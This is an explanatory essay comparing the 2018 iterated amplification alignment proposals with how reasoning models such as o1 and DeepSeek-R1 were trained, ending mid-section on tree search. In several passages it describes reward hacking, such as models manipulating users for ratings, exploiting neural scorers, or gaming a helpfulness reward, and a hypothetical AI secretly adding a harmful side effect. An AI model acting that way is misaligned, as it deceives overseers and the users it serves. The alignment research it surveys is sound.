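# What the 2018 iterated amplification proposals predicted, and how reasoning models were actually built

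## What was iterated amplification, and what is a reasoning model?

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that no person can carry out or check alone. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, developed it with colleagues in 2017 and 2018. They hoped it would keep very capable systems aligned, meaning that the systems work towards what their users want. A person splits a hard task into parts, copies of the current model do the parts, and the person combines the results. The model is then trained to produce the combined result directly, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. The method is also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA).

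A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long stretch of working before it answers. It learns to do this mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. OpenAI introduced this kind of model in September 2024, and other developers soon built their own.

Researchers hoped both methods would make models more capable than they could become by copying people. The methods differ most in where the feedback comes from, and the 2018 proposals began with the problem of where to get it.

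### The missing training signal

To improve a machine-learning system, developers need a training signal, which is some measure of how well the system is doing, such as a correct label, a demonstration to copy, or a reward. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) points out that researchers usually assume this signal already exists and study how to learn from it, although "in reality the training signal has to come from somewhere".

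*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorted tasks by where the training signal could come from. Its examples form a small grid, with supervised learning (learning from correct examples) in one row and reinforcement learning in the other.

| | A program supplies the signal | A person supplies the signal | Beyond human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
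| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

They knew of no general method for the tasks in the right-hand column. One person cannot design a whole transit system in every detail, or reliably tell whether a finished design is good by looking it over. Economic policy and the security of a large computer network pose the same difficulty. Waiting for results works in principle, since several years of growth figures give some evidence about an economic policy, but a learner that gets feedback once in several years learns very slowly. Tasks like these are hard to evaluate because neither a program nor an unaided person can judge the results easily and reliably.

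Developers can always use a substitute that is easier to measure, but Christiano and colleagues thought this dangerous as well as inaccurate. For example, if developers measure user satisfaction in place of long-term benefit to society, a system that maximises satisfaction scores may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

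### The loop, step by step

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote the standard short account of Christiano's answer. On 5 March, habryka (2018) recommended it to readers of the forum LessWrong in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*.

Cotra starts from a trade-off. If developers reward a learner for the eventual consequences of its actions, it may discover strategies that no human would have found, but it will pursue whatever the reward measures. If they train it to copy people, it stays close to known human behaviour, which is safer but limits what it can do. The loop is meant to get past that limit while still training by imitation or something nearly as narrow.

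In Cotra's example, a human expert (H) trains a model (A) to be a personal assistant. The first version, A[0], learns to follow instructions in English, write emails and schedule meetings as H would. Cotra assumes much more powerful imitation learning than existed in 2018, so A[0] is nearly as good as H. A[0] has no skill that H lacks, but it works much faster, and H can run many copies at once.

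H now delegates tasks to the copies. One works out the best time for a client's recurring team meetings, another decides what to order the client for lunch, and another balances the client's budget. H reads their results and makes the decisions. Cotra writes Amplify(H, A[0]) for the system made up of H, the copies and aids such as external memory. This system is slower and more expensive than A[0] alone, but it makes better decisions. In general, amplification is any procedure that uses many calls to a model to get better answers than one call gives. H uses a form of amplification called decomposition, which splits a question into subquestions whose answers help to answer it.

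Next comes distillation. H trains a new model, A[1], to give directly what the slow arrangement produces. In this round Amplify(H, A[0]) does the work that H did alone at the start. It is the overseer, the person, or the person helped by models, who supplies the training signal. H then works with copies of A[1], the results serve to train A[2], and so on. Cotra's pseudocode starts from a model A with random settings and repeats a single line:

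A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))

People expected much from this because, under ideal assumptions, the size of the team that the model could match would roughly double each round. Suppose that H consults two copies of the latest model in each round, that the starting model is useless, and that distillation loses nothing. Then A[1] matches one person, A[2] matches a team of three (H and two copies of A[1]), A[3] matches seven people, and A[n] matches 2ⁿ − 1, which is 1,023 after ten rounds. Each round takes only one person and two calls to a model, so nobody ever has to assemble such a team. The argument depends heavily on the assumptions that distillation loses nothing and that a large team working on a problem in pieces can solve what one person cannot.

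The purpose of iterated amplification was safety. If every copy behaves as a well-meaning human assistant would, the larger arrangement might too, and so might a model that imitates it. Christiano calls this disposition corrigibility, which he uses broadly to mean that an AI tends to keep its overseers informed, in control and able to correct it. *Iterated Amplification*, a collection he later put together, includes essays on corrigibility and on the intuitions behind the loop, along with descriptions of the loop itself. Christiano remarks there that the intuitions may matter more than the scheme.

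Christiano and colleagues implemented the template as a working program for answering questions. H receives a question and asks a fixed number of subquestions, one after another. The model answers each, and H composes a final answer. A second model learns to predict what H does at each step, so it can take H's place and generate most of the training data. The main model learns from the resulting question-answer pairs by supervised learning, though Christiano and colleagues expected that in many important applications the amplified system would instead define a reward for the model to maximise. The finished model learns to answer in one go, by whatever method works, without keeping the steps of the decomposition.

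They tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break a question down, while ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. They acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can break interesting real-world tasks into parts.

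### AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration

A version of the loop already worked in the board game Go. On 18 October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the game without human examples. A day later, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) presented the program as a proof of concept for the alignment strategy.

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network, which takes the board position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move, written p, and an estimate of who will win, written v. The network could play without search by picking the most probable move, but AlphaGo Zero uses a tree search to explore possible continuations, 1,600 times for each move in the main three-day training run. The search favours moves that have a high p and have turned out well so far, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. The number of times it visited each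 move then determines a second set of probabilities, π. Moves chosen using π are usually much stronger than those chosen using p.

The program plays whole games against itself in this way, and at the end of each game the rules determine the winner, z. Training moves p towards π and v towards z. In the notation of Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, it minimises

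(z − v)² − πᵀ log p

plus a term that keeps the network's weights small. The first part penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal those of the search. A better network then guides a better search, which sets a higher standard for the network. In Christiano's phrase, p "chases this moving target".

AlphaGo Zero began by playing random moves. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017).

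The search corresponds to amplification, and the training step to distillation. Silver and colleagues rated a larger network after about 40 days of training and 29 million games. The network had an Elo rating of 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with the search, on a scale where a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. Distillation had still not made the network alone as strong as the network with the search, so the superhuman player was the two together.

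The general form of this method is expert iteration, which improves a policy by search, trains the policy on the search's choices, and repeats. A policy is the model treated as a rule that maps a situation to an action or a text. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) named the method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, some months before AlphaGo Zero appeared. They call the network the apprentice and the search the expert, and compare them to quick intuition and slow deliberation in people. In each round, the apprentice plays games against itself, the expert chooses moves in positions from those games, and a new apprentice learns to imitate the expert and then guides the next expert's search.

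Their experiments used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. A search guided by a trained apprentice won 97% of its games against the same search without one. The apprentice made the search about twice as slow, but the extra time hardly accounts for the result. When the researchers instead doubled the number of simulations in the plain search, it won only 56% of its games.

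Iterated amplification keeps the cycle but, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, has no outside objective. Hex and Go have rules that settle who won, and the search works towards winning. In amplification, what counts as a good answer is only implicit in how the human divides the question and combines the answers. One commenter on Christiano's essay saw this as a weakness, because a simulated game of Go produces a winner even if both sides play badly, so AlphaGo Zero always gets some information from outside its own judgement, while a model that consults copies of itself does not.

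### What a reasoning model is

A reasoning model starts out as a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. A base model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including worked solutions to problems. Starting from such a model is a large departure from the 2018 pseudocode, which began with random parameters.

Chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Language models could produce it before anyone trained them specifically to do so. By 2022, researchers had found that including examples of worked reasoning in the prompt, or just the instruction "Let's think step by step", got models to write a chain of thought and improved their results on complex tasks. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

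OpenAI's o1 was the first widely known reasoning model. In the safety report published with it, OpenAI (2024) describes o1 as trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) adds that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break tricky steps into simpler ones and change approach when one was failing. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 12%. o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem.

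OpenAI did not disclose what it rewarded o1 for. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported that a base model had learned to reason well through reinforcement learning alone. Training rewarded the model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers.

One problem from DeepSeek's training data involves n positive numbers a₁, a₂, …, aₙ that add up to 17. Sₙ is the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k − 1)² + aₖ²) for k from 1 to n. The task is to find the only positive integer n for which Sₙ is an integer.

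Each square root is the length of a sloping line that runs aₖ across and 2k − 1 up. Laid end to end, the lines run 17 across and n² up, because the first n odd numbers add up to n². The shortest such path is straight, so Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 289). If Sₙ is a whole number m, then (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289. The only factors that fit are 1 and 289, which give m = 145 and n = 12.

The chain of thought that DeepSeek printed for this problem begins with the same picture and then turns to calculus. Partway through, the model writes "Wait, that seems too simplified" and checks its earlier steps. At the end, it confirms that n = 12 gives 145 and puts 12 in a box.

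A program marks such an answer by comparing the number in the box with the known solution. This is an outcome reward, a training reward that depends only on the final result. It is also a verifiable reward, because an automatic check computes it. The check can instead be a proof checker or, for programming problems, a set of tests. A muddled solution that ends in 12 gets full marks for accuracy, while a careful one with a slip in its last line gets none. The alternative, process supervision, gives feedback on the individual steps of a solution, not only on its result.

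Problems with a known answer belong in the left-hand column of the 2018 grid, where Christiano and colleagues called producing a training signal "trivial". They designed amplification for problems in the right-hand column.

The word "distillation" now has a second use. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on reasoning that R1 had written, which made them much better at reasoning. This is trace distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's written reasoning. The smaller model learns to reproduce the intermediate steps, whereas the model in Cotra's loop learns to imitate what a person and many copies of the model produce together without going through their intermediate steps.

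### The order of events

- **May 2017:** Anthony, Tian and Barber publish expert iteration.
- **October 2017:** DeepMind announces AlphaGo Zero, and Christiano's essay on it follows the next day.
- **March 2018:** Cotra's summary of the loop appears.
- **October 2018:** Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei publish their paper with the toy experiments.
- **2020 to 2023:** Large pretrained language models, among them OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, become the usual starting point for research on reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting spreads from 2022.
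- **12 September 2024:** OpenAI releases o1-preview, an early version of o1.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, with a description of its training and a model that anyone can download.
- **Late 2026:** Reasoning models work as agents, which use tools and carry long tasks through by themselves or in teams. OpenAI has withdrawn o1-preview from its service for developers and marked o1 as deprecated.

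## What exactly did the early writing predict, and how firmly?

Christiano and his colleagues wrote mostly about what a training method could achieve and what researchers ought to try, and much less about what AI developers would actually do. This matters when comparing their work with reasoning models, because the way those models were built can prove a forecast about developers wrong, but not a recommendation to researchers.

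A forecast is a statement that something will happen. A conditional claim is a statement that a system will be safe or capable if developers train it a certain way. The claim stays untested if nobody trains a system that way. A recommendation is advice on what to build or study, and developers may ignore it even if it is good.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano wrote that if powerful AI systems came to look like AlphaGo Zero "by good fortune", a way of improving a policy while keeping it aligned "might get us much of the way to an aligned AI". This claim is conditional, and he did not predict that powerful systems would look like AlphaGo Zero.

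### The outright forecasts

Christiano did make a few forecasts. In *Prize for probable problems*, a March 2018 post, he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He said he was looking for aligned versions of two existing techniques. One was model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards how to act without planning ahead. The other was the method of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, which does plan ahead. He thought these were "the most likely forms for powerful AI systems in the short term", but gave no date or probability.

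A second forecast is more directly relevant to reasoning models. In late 2018 DeepMind published a research agenda on reward modelling, which means learning a reward function from people's judgements. Commenting on it, Christiano said he thought it "quite likely that training strategies will have this form", even if nobody ever read his work.

Christiano used "this form" very broadly, to mean any process that combined some kind of amplification with some kind of distillation. Splitting tasks into pieces was the main candidate for amplification, but he allowed many others. AlphaGo Zero, expert iteration and DeepMind's plan all qualified. He said it was not obvious to him what fell outside the framework, though he did exclude debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. A training process could therefore fulfil this forecast without breaking questions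 into subquestions or involving a person.

The third forecast was about OpenAI's own project. In the October 2018 announcement, Christiano and Amodei called their work so far preliminary and said later versions would likely include feedback from actual humans.

### Eight claims

Most of the remaining statements are conditional claims or recommendations. Christiano began collecting them in November 2018 with a preface that describes the method as "best understood as a research program rather than a worked out solution". He still thought it was the most concrete framework then available for aligning powerful machine learning.

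Eight claims from this writing bear on how developers later built reasoning models:

1. Calling a model many times gives better training targets. On 19 October 2017, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano wrote of a model A that "we call A many times in order to produce more intelligent judgments". Training then teaches A to make such judgements directly.
2. Letting a policy think longer improves it and may keep it aligned. In the same essay Christiano wrote that, given a suitable starting policy, "allowing it to think longer may make it both smarter and more aligned".
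3. A person directs the decomposition. In October 2018 Christiano and colleagues wrote that "the human must be involved in this process", because the goal exists only in the way the person coordinates the copies.
4. Distillation is narrow imitation. In Cotra's summary of March 2018, developers train each new model "with narrow and safe techniques" to reproduce what the person and the copies produced together.
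5. Training needs no external reward. In their October 2018 abstract, Christiano and colleagues wrote that the method "uses no external reward function".
6. Alignment survives each round. In the preface of November 2018, Christiano wrote that the method "could let us train very intelligent agents while preserving alignment".
7. Optimising a simple proxy goes wrong. In October 2018 Christiano and colleagues warned that "aggressively optimizing that proxy can lead to pathological behavior".
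8. The method must cost little more than its unsafe rivals. In March 2018, in *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano set the goal of finding, for each powerful technique, "an analog of that technique that is aligned and works nearly as well".

The claims about the person's role, narrow distillation and cost are recommendations about how to build the system. The other five are conditional claims.

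Christiano reposted older essays in the collection during the winter of 2018–19, so some passages that look like his latest opinion are about two years older than their dates suggest. For example, *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019) appeared on LessWrong on 20 January 2019, but he had already linked to it in an essay of 6 February 2017.

### More calls and longer thought

Christiano illustrated the first claim with a question about salt and sugar. Suppose a model A cannot correctly answer which of the two is more soluble in water. A person asks A how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, and how much sugar does. A's answers are 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, so the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The person and the calls to A together form a stronger policy, which Christiano writes as A⁺.

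Christiano suggested giving A⁺ up to a day to improve on a policy that runs in one second. He thought this made the problem much easier than building a good system from scratch, since the designers already have a slightly weaker policy and can use a huge amount of computation to improve it.

Improving A once does not guarantee that repeated improvement can reach every level of ability. Christiano called a policy C reachable from A if A⁺ is at least as good as C, or if a chain of intermediate policies leads from A to C, each no better than the amplification of the one before. If some policies can't be reached, the policies split into a lower and an upper group, and amplifying a policy from the lower group never produces one as good as any in the upper group. Christiano called this an obstruction. Ideally, the process could start from a policy that does nothing and reach every policy that the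 developers' models can run.

Christiano did not claim to have shown this, and he proposed a test case that he said sounded like a hard problem. In it, many copies of a person have to write a very good textbook on general relativity, but each copy works for only one day and none has ever encountered calculus. Perhaps no copy can learn enough in a day to understand the theory. The copies would then have to write correct sentences while the understanding was spread across all of them.

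Christiano and colleagues also conceded that dividing an interesting problem into separate pieces "can be much less efficient than considering the problem holistically", which was one reason to let the trained model find its own way of answering.

Christiano gave differing opinions of how hard this would be. At the end of *Capability amplification*, he judged the problem less tractable than the others he had outlined and an unlikely choice for machine-learning researchers interested in alignment. In his October 2017 essay on AlphaGo Zero, he called designing amplification that preserves alignment "a tractable problem today". The more hopeful remark came later, although the collection shows the dates in the opposite order.

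Christiano imagined a policy that updates a workspace of notes, so that applying it many times amounts to thinking longer about an issue. For this to preserve alignment, the policy had to start close enough to aligned that it "wants" to be aligned, in some sense. He distinguished this kind of thinking from the search that AlphaGo Zero performs. Such a search would not preserve alignment, he wrote, if a system used it to pursue a simple goal in the real world.

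### The person, the imitation and the reward

The October 2018 paper and Christiano's comment on DeepMind's agenda seem to contradict each other about whether the process needs a person. According to the paper, a person must take part, but Christiano wrote in the comment that "the human isn't really an essential part". He thought it reasonably likely that the process would start from a simple "core" for corrigible reasoning instead. In another exchange he put the chance that a starting algorithm could replace the human overseer at about 50%, assuming iterated amplification works at all.

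The two positions are compatible if the person's essential job is to supply the goal, because a starting core that already had the right disposition could do that instead. Under the 2018 paper's proposal, a sufficiently sophisticated model might also take over the practical work of choosing the subquestions. Training without a person therefore departs from the paper, but it conflicts with Christiano's wider view only if nothing suitable supplies the goal instead.

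The word "imitation" also covers more than copying. Cotra placed three techniques at the narrow, safer end of the range: copying an expert's behaviour, inferring the expert's near-term aims, and learning from frequent rewards for actions that the overseer considers reasonable. The third is reinforcement learning, which Christiano favoured. In his March 2017 essay, each new agent learns by maximising a reward function based on the overseer's judgements. In the comment on DeepMind's agenda, he wrote that he usually had semi-supervised reinforcement learning in mind, in which the learner sees its reward on only some of its attempts. In notes on someone else's 2019 summary, he called maximising the overseer's approval his preferred approach to distillation.

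At least one reader of Cotra's summary noticed that training a model by imitation and training it by reward were different proposals, and asked for separate names. The reader thought it safe to train a model to copy what a person and several models produce together, but unsafe to train it to maximise a reward assigned by that group.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put more weight on exact imitation than Christiano did. They argued about it in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a critique Yudkowsky wrote in March 2018, with replies added by Christiano. Yudkowsky thought the most interesting idea in the proposal was that a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original. A system that only scores well, he argued, might also do something harmful that its developers don't check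 for. In his example, an AI writes a program that solves Rubik's Cubes but also secretly sends mobile-phone signals.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would avoid this problem, but he did not find it plausible and said his approach did not depend on it. He hoped a smarter overseer could inspect the weaker agent's reasoning and notice the side effect, and that other techniques would find situations where an agent was likely to fail badly. He expected imperfect copies to make many mistakes, but he aimed for them to be "a lot dumber" without becoming misaligned as a result.

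The claim that training needs no external reward leaves room for reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues listed supervised learning among the simplifications in their experiments, and suspected that they would use a learned reward in many important applications. That reward would come from the judgements of the person and the copies. The claim therefore rules out only a reward from outside that process, such as the result of a game.

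When a commenter pointed out that every game of Go ends with a real winner, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was in a sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification, which has no outside reward, and more likely to be stable. This concern was part of the reason for running the 2018 experiments.

Christiano and colleagues warned only about learners that aggressively optimise a proxy, meaning a measure that merely correlates with what people want. They cited Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and wrote that such optimisation "can" produce bad behaviour and, at large scale, "could" lead to systemic crashes. They did not regard every automatic reward as a proxy, and they had no objection to training on a game's score, which is the real objective in a game.

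### Keeping the system aligned

The claim that alignment survives each round mattered most for safety, and Christiano attached the most conditions to it. In the preface, he wrote that the method depended on "a few key hopes". The process would start with an aligned human. If all the hopes came true, a team of the smartest agents trained so far would always be a suitable overseer for a slightly smarter successor.

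The March 2017 essay presents the same argument as an induction. A benign overseer produces a benign agent if distillation works, and that agent produces a benign next overseer if amplification works. Christiano warned that nobody had formalised this argument and that doing so might be impossible. Each agent might be benign only with high probability, and the chance of failure might grow exponentially with each round. If it doubled each time, a risk of one in a thousand would become near certainty after ten rounds. He said the amplification step would then have to meet a stricter standard. His largest technical uncertainty was whether training could make systems robust enough to avoid malign behaviour in general.

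*Prize for probable problems* listed obstacles that might "totally kill" the approach. Some important parts of thinking might be too large to learn safely from a person and impossible to split up safely. Amplification might magnify certain errors along with ability. Corrigibility might be incoherent, too hard to learn, or unable to survive amplification. Guaranteeing safe behaviour in the worst case might be impossible, and an overseer might be unable to recognise catastrophic behaviour even if amplification worked well.

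He awarded $5,000 to Wei Dai for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. Another $3,000 went to the commenter eric_langlois for an argument about malicious inputs. One defence is to show each copy too little information to corrupt it. The commenter argued that the copies together might behave like a general-purpose computer, which could run any program given the right input. The whole system would then be unsafe even though each copy was safe. The remaining $2,000 went to William_S for explaining a design constraint that would make people less optimistic about the scheme.

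Christiano also told Yudkowsky that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if someone persuaded him that either informed oversight (the overseer's ability to see into a weaker agent's reasoning) or reliability was impossible. He added that he did not think anyone was claiming to be done with the alignment problem.

### Keeping the cost down

Christiano wanted aligned systems to need almost no extra resources because he expected systems that needed many more to lose out to competitors. If safety made an AI system much slower or weaker, whoever accepted the greatest risk would have the most powerful systems. Governments might prevent this through regulation and international agreement, but the more resources alignment required, the harder that would be. He wanted the fraction of resources spent on alignment to shrink towards zero as systems became more powerful.

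In the March 2017 essay he worked out how the training costs add up:

total overhead = r + c × k

Here r is the slowdown from learning a reward function and making the system robust, c is the number of overseer calls per model call, and k is the ratio of the resources used by one overseer call to those used by one model call. He gave r = 10%, c = 0.01% (one overseer call per 10,000 model calls) and k = 1,000 as an acceptable example, for a total overhead of 20%.

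Training a sequence of agents could add more training time. But if each agent takes only a fifth as long to train as the next, the earlier agents together add just 25% to the last agent's training time. He also considered training a single agent continuously while it helped to oversee itself. He thought this would take less training and be more practical, but the agent might learn to manipulate its own reward.

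These figures were targets. The only measurement of computation came from the toy experiments, where Christiano and colleagues found that amplification took about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning from correct answers. Cotra thought it reasonable to expect the finished model to need no more computation to run than its rivals, since it would be an ordinary trained model, but she left open how many resources training would take.

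In an exchange at MIRI, Yudkowsky listed his conditions for taking an interest in the scheme, including a slowdown closer to twentyfold than to a millionfold. Christiano was stricter, replying that "even a 10x slowdown is almost totally doomed".

A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* doubted that the method could come close to that standard. The commenter considered a narrow version, in which distillation uses only supervised learning and whatever makes it safe, and estimated how much longer OpenAI would need to build a generally capable system this way than by the fastest unsafe method. They gave a 5% chance that it would take at most twice as long, 30% for at most ten times as long and 60% for at most a hundred times.

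### The stated odds

Christiano's best-known probability, which the same commenter quoted in that discussion, comes from the end of the March 2017 essay. He wrote that there was "a very good chance, perhaps as high as 50%" that the basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art model-free agents, so 50% was the top of his range. He was estimating whether the strategy could work, not whether any developer would use it. The estimate also covers only model-free reinforcement learning, and the essay named systems that plan extensively with a model of their environment as a likely obstacle.

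Two other figures of about 50% are easy to confuse with this one. The first is his estimate of the chance that a starting algorithm could replace the human overseer if iterated amplification works. The second appears in the discussion under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, where he said he normally put the chance that "we'd be fine without any kind of coordination" at about 50%. Another participant asked whether "fine" meant that humanity survives or that the future turns out nearly as good as possible, and whether the figure covered AI alone or every threat to humanity.

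## How were reasoning models trained from 2024 onward?

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 but published little about its training. OpenAI called the training process "highly data-efficient" and wrote that the constraints on scaling it up differ substantially from those on pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. In the safety report, OpenAI listed the sources of the pretraining data: public web data, scientific literature, paywalled material from partner organisations and datasets built in-house. OpenAI did not identify the reinforcement-learning algorithm or the problems it used to train o1.

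Outsiders had to infer the rest, including whether o1 explored a tree of possible next steps, as AlphaGo Zero does. *o1 a technical primer*, an analysis on the AI Alignment Forum, concluded that o1 uses no explicit search algorithm. On this reading, training makes the model better at searching within a single chain of thought, where it can try an approach, abandon it and try another.

DeepSeek's account of R1, first published in January 2025, describes a method of this kind in detail. OpenAI may have used a different method, but the account shows that a fairly simple one gives similar results. R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt at each, and a later version of o1 solved 79.2%.

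### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning from a base model

DeepSeek began with an experimental model called R1-Zero. To make it, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), without first training it on worked examples. DeepSeek used a fixed prompt that instructed the model to reason before answering, and gave equal weight to the rewards for a correct answer and for the required format.

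This method needs questions whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek's reasoning dataset included 26,000 mathematics problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems, and programming tasks with tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. It also avoided using a neural network to score the reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit such scorers during large-scale training.

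To turn the scores into training, DeepSeek used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm it had developed earlier. GRPO compares several answers to the same question:

1. The current model writes a group of G answers to a question.
2. The marking program gives each answer a reward, r₁ to r_G.
3. The algorithm computes an advantage for each answer, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

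   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. Each right answer earns 1 and each wrong one earns 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and a wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. If all eight answers also earned a point for their format, the advantages would stay the same, because each reward and the mean would both rise by 1.

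A correct answer counts for more when correct answers are rare. If only one answer in 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.87. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

The full objective limits how far one round of training can move the model. For each question, GRPO maximises the average over the group of

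min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here ρᵢ is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer i, divided by the probability given by the version that wrote the answer. The ratio starts at 1 and rises as training makes the answer more likely. Once it passes 1 + ε for a good answer, or falls below 1 − ε for a bad one, moving it further doesn't increase the objective. The last term, weighted by β, penalises the model for moving away from a reference version of itself. DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over a whole run.

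The usual alternative, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network of similar size to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that this prediction is difficult for long reasoning because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. GRPO needs no such network, but it gives each answer a single advantage, so the mistaken steps in a correct answer get the same credit as the good ones.

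R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) to thousands. Words that suggest second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent.

DeepSeek's limit on answer length played a part in the growth in thinking time, though DeepSeek attributed that growth solely to the model's own adaptation. Nobody taught the model to reconsider its work, but the limit restricted how much room it had to do so. DeepSeek set the limit at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and then doubled it. It reported that accuracy and length both jumped at that point. The word "wait", which had appeared only occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, spiked after step 8,000.

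The size of the base model also mattered. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models brought no real improvement on AIME, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A later run on a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics worked, reaching 22.3%.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its training had not covered. DeepSeek therefore started again from the base model and trained R1 in four stages.

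| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning from the base model | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | Imitation of a few thousand starting examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Imitation of about 800,000 samples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
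| R1 | Final reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

DeepSeek made most of the starting examples by generating many solutions with R1-Zero and keeping those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural, conversational style, another DeepSeek model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek wanted the reasoning in the first person because users find that more engaging. It warned that this style might lead users to trust the model too much, and that the vivid reasoning mostly reflected DeepSeek's own engineering choices.

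Training on these examples improved R1's ability to follow instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points. DeepSeek attributed the drop to the small size of the dataset. The next stage, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, recovered most of the loss. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for the share of words in its chain of thought that were in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly reduced coding performance.

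DeepSeek then used the improved model to write a much larger training set. It sampled several solutions to each problem and kept only correct ones, a procedure called rejection sampling. It also removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples on writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks. It then went back to the base model and trained it on the combined set, which it also used to train its smaller distilled models.

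In the final stage, DeepSeek kept automatic marking for reasoning problems but added two reward models for general requests, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared, and the safety model from 106,000 labelled responses. DeepSeek used these general requests and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. Longer training against the helpfulness model led to reward hacking, with the reward continuing to rise while performance on programming contests fell.

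The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives a similar reason for the order of the stages. Rule-based rewards come first because reasoning skills are fragile at the start, and preference rewards become feasible only once those skills are secure.

R1 solved only about a quarter of a problem more than R1-Zero, on average, on the 15-problem AIME, and it did worse on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). The later training stages helped far more with programming contests and everyday requests. DeepSeek estimated that training R1-Zero and R1 cost $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding the training of the base model.

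### Search in training

DeepSeek also tried a method much closer to AlphaGo Zero's. It had the model divide its answers into marked reasoning steps and used a tree search to explore different continuations, guided by a value model that estimated how promising each one was. DeepSeek then trained both models on the answers the search found and repeated the cycle.

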